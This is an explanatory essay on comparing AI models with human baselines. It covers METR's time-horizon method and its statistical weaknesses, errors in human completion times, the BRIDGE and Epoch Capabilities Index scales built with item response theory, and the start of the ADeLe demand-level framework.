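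The individual baseline suits a firm deciding whether to give a varied job to a model or to one employee. A hospital that can refer each patient to the right department should compare the model with matched specialists instead. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used matched specialists for its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with dangerous microbes. Biologists answered sets of questions tailored to their own expertise, and their median score was below 31%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives an AI model's results on the test, notes that the human figure comes from these subsets, not the complete test. If some subsets are harder than others, the fairest comparison is between each biologist and the model on the same subset.

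Taking the best of many experts' attempts is a good way to find out whether an item is solvable, but the resulting score depends on how many experts try. If experts' scores on a task follow a normal distribution, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three is 0.85 above and the best of ten is 1.54 above. Recruiting more experts therefore raises the baseline, even if they are no better than the first few.

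Jaffe and Sherburn had an average of three experts attempt each task and used the best attempt as the human baseline, which Anthropic's Opus 5.5 exceeded. On average, the experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the model to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison favoured the people because it set their best attempt on each task against the model's average over several runs, so the model's advantage over a typical expert is probably larger.

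Testers can pool a model's attempts too, as pass@4 does. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the two runs together solved eight different problems. Pooling raised the score by a third, so a pooled score for eight human teams is best compared with a pooled score for eight runs of the model.

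## Human completion time as a measure of difficulty

When specialists attempt an item, testers can record how long they take as well as score their work. Completion times can reveal differences in difficulty between items with the same success rate. If every engineer in a study can correct a mistyped setting and repair a damaged database, both tasks have a success rate of 100%, even if the first takes two minutes and the second takes two days.

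The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-4's is about 4 minutes, roughly the time a person needs to look up a fact online.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

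The first step is to choose tasks. The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks: 66 very short software tasks, 157 from a collection called HCAST and 5 long research problems from RE-Bench. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They take people from a second to over 20 hours, and a program can mark them all. Each has to be a single piece of work that is hard to divide, so METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task.

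METR pays people, called baseliners, to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals in the relevant fields with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reports that there are typically about four attempts per task.

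METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers finish a task in 1, 2 and 4 hours and a fourth gives up after 6 hours, the result is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2 hours. The ordinary average of the three successful times would be 2 hours 20 minutes. People's times on the same task tend to differ by multiples, and the geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR nine months after it came out, estimated that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

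METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

METR connects each model to software that lets it run commands, adjusts this setup on a separate set of practice tasks, and then runs the model about six times on every task in the suite. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating and correct the scores.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

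probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ human time)))

This is the logistic curve from item response theory, with the logarithm of human completion time in place of difficulty. Because human times set the difficulty of each task in advance, a model's ability is expressed in minutes or hours.

Say a model succeeds in 80% of its runs on one-hour tasks and 20% of its runs on 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16. Going from one hour to 16 takes four doublings, so each doubling of human time halves the odds.

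| Human time | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of success | 4:1 | 2:1 | 1:1 | 1:2 | 1:4 |
| Success rate | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The model's 50% time horizon is 4 hours and its 80% horizon is 1 hour. If all the human times had been twice as long, both horizons would have doubled.

Real results never lie exactly on a curve, so software finds the slope and horizon that make the observed results most probable. METR gives less weight to tasks that are close variants of each other, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as 4 unrelated ones. Real curves tend to be a little flatter than the example. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of METR's paper, found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

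Using the logarithm of human completion time assumes that going from 1 to 2 minutes adds as much difficulty as going from 8 to 16 hours. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine how difficulty relates to completion time, and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes.

METR uses a 50% success rate partly because higher reliability is difficult to measure. A model that succeeds 99% of the time fails only about three tasks in 300. A METR author therefore estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks in a band were broken, no model could reach 99% on it.

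### The measurements so far

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks and found that the time horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR revised the task suite in *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026.

| | 2025 suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
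| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

METR more than doubled the number of long tasks, to 31, but measured human times for only 5 of them; the other 26 times are estimates. Long tasks matter most for the newest models because they are the only tasks these models often fail.

The gap is mostly due to cost. One of the paper's authors, commenting on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, put the cost of timing people at over $150,000, not including the cost of creating the tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

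The revision also shows how much the choice of tasks matters. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Lower figures for old models and higher ones for new models make progress look faster, which is why the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. (Over the whole period since 2019 the doubling time stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR reused its old figures for the earliest models.)

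By early 2026, the best models were close to the limit of what the suite could measure. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributes this wide interval to the small number of very long tasks and to the "guesstimated" human times for many of them. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

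METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, and they include an appendix on estimating difficulty and timing people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, as well as some open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

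Faisal also notes METR's caveat that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. The measure was attractive because it used the times of people who had done the work. For tasks that take a working week, it now depends mainly on experts' judgement, as the time bands in SWE-bench Verified do.

### Errors in the human times

In March 2026, a researcher at METR estimated the errors in human completion times. Where several people had completed the same task, about 80% of their times were within a factor of three of the task's true length, as estimated from the geometric mean. Where METR had both an expert's estimate and measured times, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four.

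These figures imply that an expert's estimate is only about half as informative as one timed attempt. Averaging four attempts narrows the 80% range to a factor of about 1.65. The researcher could check estimates only for tasks that someone had completed. Few people have completed the long ones, so it is unclear how accurately experts can estimate the time for a task that takes a week.

Random errors in the times don't all cancel out. The suite has many more short tasks than long ones, so a task listed at 16 hours is more likely to be a shorter task that was overestimated than a longer task that was underestimated. A model that solves it gets credit for 16 hours of human work, which makes its 50% horizon too long. Underestimates also put some long tasks among the short ones. Models fail these unexpectedly often, which lowers the 80% horizon.

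The METR researcher tried two ways of estimating the size of this effect. The researcher first capped the listed task times at 8 hours. This reduced the horizons of recent models by 10–15%, so a few greatly overestimated tasks can't be responsible for the high figures. The researcher then added more random error to the times, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is shaky, and the researcher couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from nothing to 60% for the best models.

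The shape of the curve adds to the problem. In another test, the researcher counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as solved by Opus 4.6. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The model had occasionally failed very easy tasks, and those failures had raised its horizon because a logistic curve can only accommodate them by becoming flatter, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so there was little data on long tasks to counter this effect.

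The choice of tasks matters even more. When the researcher removed the 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because those tasks included RE-Bench's five problems, on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026), an independent reanalysis, carried the uncertainty in human completion times, which METR treats as exact, through the whole calculation. The confidence intervals became only 14% wider. They were already very wide because the suite has so few long tasks, so uncertainty about the times added little.

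An error that shifts all the times in the same direction has a larger effect. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the same factor applies to the latest results, the true value of a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are 2.3 times too long, every model's horizon is also 2.3 times too long, and the trend has the same slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the error would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

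The trend is less reliable if the error grows with task length. Suppose METR's times are right for short tasks but twice as long as they should be for the longest. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. If horizons have grown across that whole range, the error accounts for only one of those doublings, and correcting it would lengthen the long-run doubling time by about 8%. But if the whole error fell within a single year with three apparent doublings, correcting it would leave two, and that year's doubling time would be six months instead of four.

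The METR author credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with a similar worry that METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the long tasks have no measured times. The new figure of 3.6 months has the same weakness, since it describes recent progress and relies on a suite in which most times are estimated.

### Leaving out failed attempts

In the earlier example, METR's method excludes the fourth engineer's attempt, which lasted 6 hours without success. Yet the attempt is some evidence that the task takes longer than 2 hours. If the engineer had finished at 6 hours, the geometric mean of all four times would have been the fourth root of 1 × 2 × 4 × 6, or about 2.6 hours. The engineer would actually have needed more than 6 hours, or would never have finished.

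Survival analysis is the standard way to use such incomplete records. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study and are known only to have lived at least that long. Similarly, a failed six-hour attempt can count as a completion time of more than six hours. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28–47%. Leaving them out therefore probably makes models look less capable than they are, while random errors in the times have the opposite effect.

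METR's author accepts that including failures would increase the estimated task lengths, but explains that baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. If an engineer quits after 20 minutes because of another job, that attempt provides almost no evidence of how long the task takes. If many failures were like this, survival analysis would overcorrect, and the right adjustment would be smaller than 28–47%. To estimate how much smaller, METR would need to know why each person stopped.

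Dropping failures can also mean that times for easy and hard tasks reflect different levels of skill. Almost everyone completes an easy task, so its time describes a typical baseliner. If only the best engineers complete a hard task, its time describes them, and a typical engineer would have needed longer. The same happens if METR gives harder tasks to stronger people. Both effects would make long tasks look shorter than they are, so recent horizons would be too low and progress would be faster than it appears. ErnestScribbler calls the assignment of stronger people to harder tasks the one bias that could change the doubling time and can't be tested with the available data, and has asked METR for the data needed to test it.

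### Whether the baseliners were slow

Many objections to METR's figures instead hold that the baseliners took too long. One is that a contractor on a one-off test has less reason to hurry than an engineer whose product is down, and less reason to keep going when the work gets frustrating. METR did ask people to work as quickly as possible, but that request alone isn't a strong incentive.

If better-motivated people would take half as long on every task, every horizon would halve. That would matter a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a model can do a day's work, but it would set the trend back by only one doubling. If motivation matters little on a ten-minute task but a lot on a ten-hour one, which seems plausible, the slope of the trend would change too.

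Weak motivation is a bigger problem for comparisons of reliability. The baseliners often failed, and if half of them failed on eight-hour tasks, a model with a 50% success rate on those tasks would be as reliable as they were. If many people failed because they lost interest, the task length beyond which people are more reliable than the model would depend on how motivated they were. METR avoids this problem by using a fixed 50% success rate, but its time horizon therefore doesn't show whether a model is more or less reliable than a person.

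The times may also be too long because the baseliners lack context. They have the relevant skills but have never seen the particular code or data, whereas an engineer at work usually knows the project well. METR agrees that its figures probably overestimate how long an expert takes for this reason, but argues that the comparison is fair because the AI systems lack the same context. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

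The reply is convincing about fairness, but it limits how an employer can use the number. If a task takes a newcomer two hours and the person who maintains the code 20 minutes, a model that completes it saves the maintainer at most 20 minutes, minus the time spent explaining the task and checking the result.

Completion times also depend on how skilled the baseliners are. METR's author says that top engineers, such as those at the leading AI companies, would be faster than METR's pool. No single group is the correct one, and the author thinks measuring everyone in the same way matters more than picking the ideal people. This is a good defence of the trend, but it offers less support for any single horizon, because a time horizon of a week measured against one group might be three days against another.

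### What a time horizon does not mean

A time horizon of 8 hours refers to how long the tasks take a human, not how long the model works. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up.

A model with an 8-hour time horizon may succeed consistently on some 8-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. When GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives such a model the same job every week will probably see it succeed nearly always or almost never, but they can't predict which from human completion time alone.

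People also cannot safely delegate every task shorter than the horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially if mistakes are expensive or hard to spot. In the worked example, the model with a 4-hour horizon would fail one in five one-hour tasks.

Time horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. A METR author reports that they are similar for mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. The author puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

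In some domains, human time predicts model success so poorly that a time horizon would be meaningless. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) therefore excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models. At that rate, a 16-hour task would have only about 2.7 times the odds of failure of a one-hour task, compared with 16 times in the worked example. OpenAI found something similar with SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but price did not correlate with whether a model succeeded.

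Even within software and AI research, METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and a program that checks the result, and none requires working with other people. The 2025 paper found that models did worse on its messier tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the difference is now enormous. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use in their own research. According to Faisal's account, the internal 80% horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were roughly 9 and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

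Naam derived those longer horizons, which METR didn't measure, from the models' scores on a general index of capability, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The companies' tasks also come from employees who know their projects well, and some may be impossible for anyone. But only very large errors could explain away a factor of 33. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do less well on the work its employees give them than on the tasks in METR's original suite. A company that wants to know how much of its own work a model can do would learn more from timing its staff on a sample of that work than from METR's chart.

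## Placing models and human difficulty on one scale

Timing specialists is expensive, and strictly speaking every new benchmark needs its own study. Running AI models on the items costs much less. Researchers can use item response theory to estimate each item's difficulty from the models' successes and failures. They can then convert those estimates into human completion times, using items that people have already been timed on as anchors.

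### The two-parameter curve

The Rasch model gives each item a single number, its difficulty. The two-parameter logistic model adds a slope, which testing specialists call discrimination:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

P is the probability that a test-taker solves the item, θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its slope. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of solving the item is still 50%. The slope controls how quickly that chance changes as ability moves above or below the difficulty. If an item has a slope of 2, an AI model one point above its difficulty has an 88% chance of solving it and a model one point below has a 12% chance. With a slope of 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the item separates the two models poorly. Items with a wrong answer key often have low slopes, because strong models fail them too.

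Software searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that make the observed results most probable. The models don't all have to attempt the same items. If several models have attempted both benchmark X and benchmark Y, their results show how the items in X compare with those in Y. The software can then place a model that has attempted only Y on the same scale as the items in X.

### Why the scale needs anchors

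An AI model with an ability of 2 has about an 82% chance on an item with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1.5, because 1.5 × (2 − 1) is 1.5. Add 100 to every ability and difficulty, and the gap is still 1. Multiply every ability and difficulty by 10 and divide every slope by 10, and the product is still 1.5. All the predictions stay the same, so no amount of data from AI models can show which set of numbers is right. The scale has no natural zero and no natural unit. (The Rasch model lacks only the zero. Its slope is always 1, so stretching the scale would change the predictions.)

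Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* that the scale can run backwards, making the best model look like the worst, because flipping signs can leave the predictions unchanged. They prevent this by not allowing negative slopes.

Researchers can set the numbers by convention, for instance by making the average difficulty 0, but the numbers still don't show how hard an item is for people. In principle, two anchors, which are items with measured human completion times, are enough to make that link if equal steps in difficulty always multiply the time by the same factor. For example, if an item at difficulty 0 takes people 30 minutes and an item at difficulty 1 takes them an hour, each unit of difficulty doubles the time. The time for any single item is noisy, so in practice researchers fit a line through many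 anchors.

### From model results to human time

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) used this method to predict human completion times without timing anyone new. It combined pass/fail results from METR's 170 original tasks, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (cybersecurity challenges), MLE-bench (machine learning competitions) and GDPval (work tasks from 44 occupations). The results covered 51% of the possible model-item pairs. GPT-5, for example, had no results on METR's tasks, so its position relative to them depends on its results on the other benchmarks.

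They fitted the two-parameter curve to all the results together, which gave every item a difficulty. They then fitted a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time for METR's tasks, using the human times from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. That line converts the difficulty of an item from another benchmark into a predicted human time.

On METR's tasks, each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by about 2.26. Say that a difficulty of 0 corresponds to 30 minutes (an invented figure). The predicted time is then 30 × 2.26^b minutes:

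| Difficulty | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted human time | 13 minutes | 30 minutes | 68 minutes | 153 minutes |

An AI model with an ability of 2 has a 50% chance of solving items of difficulty 2, so its 50% time horizon would be 153 minutes. The factor of 2.26 is specific to this fit. If Liu and colleagues had doubled every value on their scale, the factor would be about 1.50 per unit and the predicted times would be the same.

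The line has an R² of 0.81, so difficulty accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. That is a close fit for such varied tasks, but predictions for single tasks can still be far off. If the tasks' times had a standard deviation of four doublings, the typical error would be about 1.7 doublings, or a factor of a little over 3.

Liu and colleagues also used the line to estimate time horizons. The best model in their data reached about two hours, and horizons doubled roughly every six months. This result is only partly independent of METR's work, although they describe it as independent validation of METR's trend. Most of the ability estimates come from other benchmarks, but the conversion to hours depends entirely on METR's human completion times, including any errors in them.

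Benchmarks with similar 50% horizons can have very different 80% horizons if their items' slopes differ. The best models' 50% horizon was 1.4 hours on METR's tasks and 1.8 hours on GDPval, but their 80% horizon was 54 minutes on METR's tasks and 20 minutes on GDPval. GDPval's items have much lower slopes on average (1.10, compared with 3.92 for METR's tasks), so a model's ability has to be far above an item's difficulty for the model to solve it reliably.

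### Testing the predictions

Cybench provides the most encouraging test. Its tasks come from hacking competitions, and each has a first-solve time, which is how long it took before anyone solved it. Liu and colleagues compared these times with four sets of predictions:

| Method | Tasks within half to double the recorded time | R² |
|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE | 12 of 13 (92.3%) | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Pro's direct estimate | 5 of 13 | 0.19 |
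| GPT-5.2's direct estimate | 1 of 13 | −0.60 |
| Share of models that solved the task, converted to time in the same way | 2 of 13 | −1.37 |

A negative R² means the predictions were less accurate than using the average time for every task. The plain success rate did badly because it doesn't account for how capable the models were, so a task that mostly strong models attempted looks easier than it is.

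With only 13 tasks, the true share within that range could be anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%. An R² of 0.45 also seems low when 12 of the 13 tasks fell within the range. R² compares the errors with the spread of the recorded times, so either the one miss was large or the times were close together. If they were close together, guessing the same middling time for every task would also have put many tasks within the range.

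The close match in level is also a little surprising. A first-solve time is the fastest of many attempts, while METR averages the times of the people it hired who succeeded, so a line fitted to METR's times should overestimate first-solve times unless something else cancels the difference.

More seriously, Liu and colleagues left out every Cybench task that no model had solved. They had a good statistical reason, since the results for such a task would look the same whether its difficulty was slightly or enormously above the best model's ability. But the omission removed the tasks on which the method was most likely to fail. Cybench includes tasks with first-solve times of over 24 hours, while the chart of the 13 tested tasks runs only to about four hours. The long tasks that remain are also unusual, because at least one model could do them.

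Timing people can give a reliable human time for tasks that are still beyond AI, which BRIDGE can't do. A similar problem will arise with easy tasks as models improve, because results can't set a lower limit on the difficulty of a task that every model solves. Researchers will have to keep running old, weak models to avoid this.

BRIDGE placed 41.6% of the 500 SWE-bench Verified items in the time band that OpenAI's raters had chosen. Always choosing the most common band, 15 minutes to an hour, would have been right for 52%. BRIDGE's estimates contain some information about the order of the items, with a weighted kappa of 0.23, where constant guessing would score 0. Their main problem is that they are too short. BRIDGE correctly placed 77% of the items rated under 15 minutes, but only 18% of those rated between 15 minutes and an hour.

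The raters' bands are estimates too, but correcting them would probably widen the gap, because the few engineers METR timed on tasks in the shortest bands mostly took longer than the raters had expected. The contamination that OpenAI found is a likelier explanation for the gap. A model that has memorized a fix from its training data can easily solve a long task, and BRIDGE would then estimate that the task takes people little time.

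Language models' direct estimates were also worse here. GPT-5.2 put only 6.6% of the items in the right band and misplaced all 261 items in the most common band. Liu and colleagues had told the models to assume that the engineer would write proper tests and check that the fix broke nothing else. The raters may have had less work in mind, which would explain part of the models' overestimate. On Cybench, both language models put the tasks in roughly the right order but overestimated how long they take.

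The software may also have added some error. Liu and colleagues cite the py-irt package for their fit, and Qu and colleagues found in simulations that py-irt recovered the true values much less accurately than other methods. But Qu and colleagues ran it with a faster, approximate technique, so their result may not apply to BRIDGE.

### Where the line bends

BRIDGE models difficulty as a linear function of the logarithm of human completion time. But when Nguyen and Fithian fitted a curve instead of a straight line to METR's suite of 228 tasks, they found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

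A flat stretch causes more trouble for BRIDGE than for METR because BRIDGE infers time from difficulty. If 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI models, the models' results can't be used to tell them apart. About nine in ten SWE-bench Verified items are in the two bands on either side of the 15-minute mark, which is in the middle of this stretch, so BRIDGE's poor sorting of those items is about what one would expect.

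METR's published horizons are almost a pure measure of ability. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their own fit to match METR's chart, the two agreed almost perfectly (R² of 0.996). The horizons they calculated with the bent line agreed less well with METR's. METR's figures rank the models well and show the gaps between them, but the minutes are less trustworthy for models in the flat stretch. Nobody knows the line's shape beyond 30 hours, because the suite has no tasks that long.

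### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index covers many more benchmarks than BRIDGE by giving up the detail. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each AI model has one ability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−slope × (ability − difficulty))

The formula is the same two-parameter curve, but it predicts the percentage score on a whole benchmark instead of the chance of solving one item. A benchmark's slope depends on how much its items vary in difficulty. A model's score rises sharply once it reaches the items' level if they are all about equally hard, but climbs gradually if they range from easy to very hard.

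Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

Ho and colleagues placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Benchmarks usually saturate too soon to allow comparisons over many years, so the researchers linked easy old benchmarks to hard new ones through models tested on both. This makes GPT-4 and GPT-5 comparable even where no single test suits both. The researchers didn't use human results. They fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1.

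The current index instead fixes the scores of two AI models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two have no margin of error, while other models do. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126.2, with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes absolute values on the index as "meaningless by themselves". A score of 162 doesn't mean a model can do any particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of employees.

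Ho and colleagues did link the scale to human time afterwards, by comparing models' abilities with their METR time horizons. The relationship was

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85. On their original scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula gives about 4 minutes and 3 hours. METR's first measurement for GPT-5 was about 2 hours 17 minutes. When the index was launched, a doubling of the horizon corresponded to a gain of about 5 points.

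This link applies to whole models, so it can suggest a time horizon for a model that METR hasn't tested, but not how long a person takes on any individual item.

| | BRIDGE | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Pass or fail on each item | Overall score on each benchmark |
| What has a difficulty | Each item | Each benchmark |
| What fixes the scale | Human times for METR's tasks | Two AI models |
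| Main use | Estimating the human time for an item that some models solve | Comparing models that took different tests |
| Main gap | Items that no model solves | Any statement about how hard an item is for people |

Working with whole benchmarks has other drawbacks. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, it would count twice, although the items and answers would be the same. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Most models score close to zero on these, and such low scores give little indication of how far the models are from succeeding.

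### When people and models disagree about what is hard

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tried adding groups of people to the index as test-takers to put their abilities on the same scale as the models', but this led to a contradiction. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on science questions like those in GPQA, while many AI models show the opposite pattern.

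Suppose people score 95% on the puzzles and 30% on the science questions, and a model scores 30% and 95%. On a single scale, the puzzle scores imply that people are more able than the model, but the science scores imply the opposite. No choice of difficulties and positive slopes can reconcile the two.

The Lab first left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which made a single scale possible but removed evidence that didn't fit it. It then modeled every test-taker as having four separate abilities, which predicted held-out scores much better but needs far more data than exists. Only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so the Lab had to add assumptions, such as that experts in a field are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six.

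### Links learned on software tasks

BRIDGE avoids the contradiction by using people only to supply times for METR's tasks, which are mostly software work. Its line is safe to use in another subject only if tasks in that subject are about as hard for AI models as software tasks of the same length.

Tasks that take people the same amount of time often differ in difficulty for models. METR estimates that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for programming. If so, a screen task that takes a person one minute is as hard for a model as a programming task that takes a person 40 to 100 minutes, and BRIDGE's line would put the screen task's human time at 40 to 100 minutes instead of one. In some subjects there may be no useful line to find. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies, one on understanding videos and one on a broad range of paid work,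 in which human time barely predicted whether AI models succeeded.

The index can mislead in a similar way. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software benchmarks alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. Converting the overall scores into time horizons for software would rank the two models in the wrong order.

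Both of BRIDGE's tests against recorded or rated times were in computing, so they don't show whether its estimates hold in other subjects. Its estimates for GDPval cluster around 4 to 15 minutes, which looks short for tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote to reflect their real work. Liu and colleagues had no human times to check these estimates against. They had Gemini 3 Pro mark the responses without seeing an expert's answer. If it passed work that a professional would reject, the tasks would look easier than they are and the estimated human times would be too short.

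Researchers can test whether the old line holds for the new subject by timing people on some of its items, perhaps 20 that range from easy to hard for AI models, and plotting the times against the estimated difficulties. If the points lie along the old line, they can keep using it. If the points form a parallel line, a single correction factor is enough, and if the line is steeper or shallower, the subject needs its own conversion. Timing 20 items takes much less work than timing a whole benchmark, but it requires specialists who can finish the hard ones.

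## Difficulty levels tied to the world population

A single difficulty scale fails when people and AI models find different things hard. One alternative is to rate each item separately for each kind of demand it makes. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature in April 2026) did this with a framework called ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels). A follow-up project has tried to tie ADeLe's levels to the share of all living people who could solve an item. If that worked, any benchmark could have a human scale without anyone taking the test.

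### What an item demands

ADeLe rates each item on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two are volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the item, and atypicality, which is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks or online.

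Levels run from 0 (no demand) to 5+, and each has a written description and three examples. On most of the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. One item can have very different levels on different scales. In one psychology test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the child taking the test has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest this item may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

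GPT-4o used the descriptions to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing about 290,000 ratings. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale, so making that many ratings would have taken them roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 items for each scale, with three people rating each item. They discussed any item on which their ratings differed by two levels or more and settled the rest by majority vote. The measure of agreement was

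r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings of an item) / (variance if all levels were equally likely)

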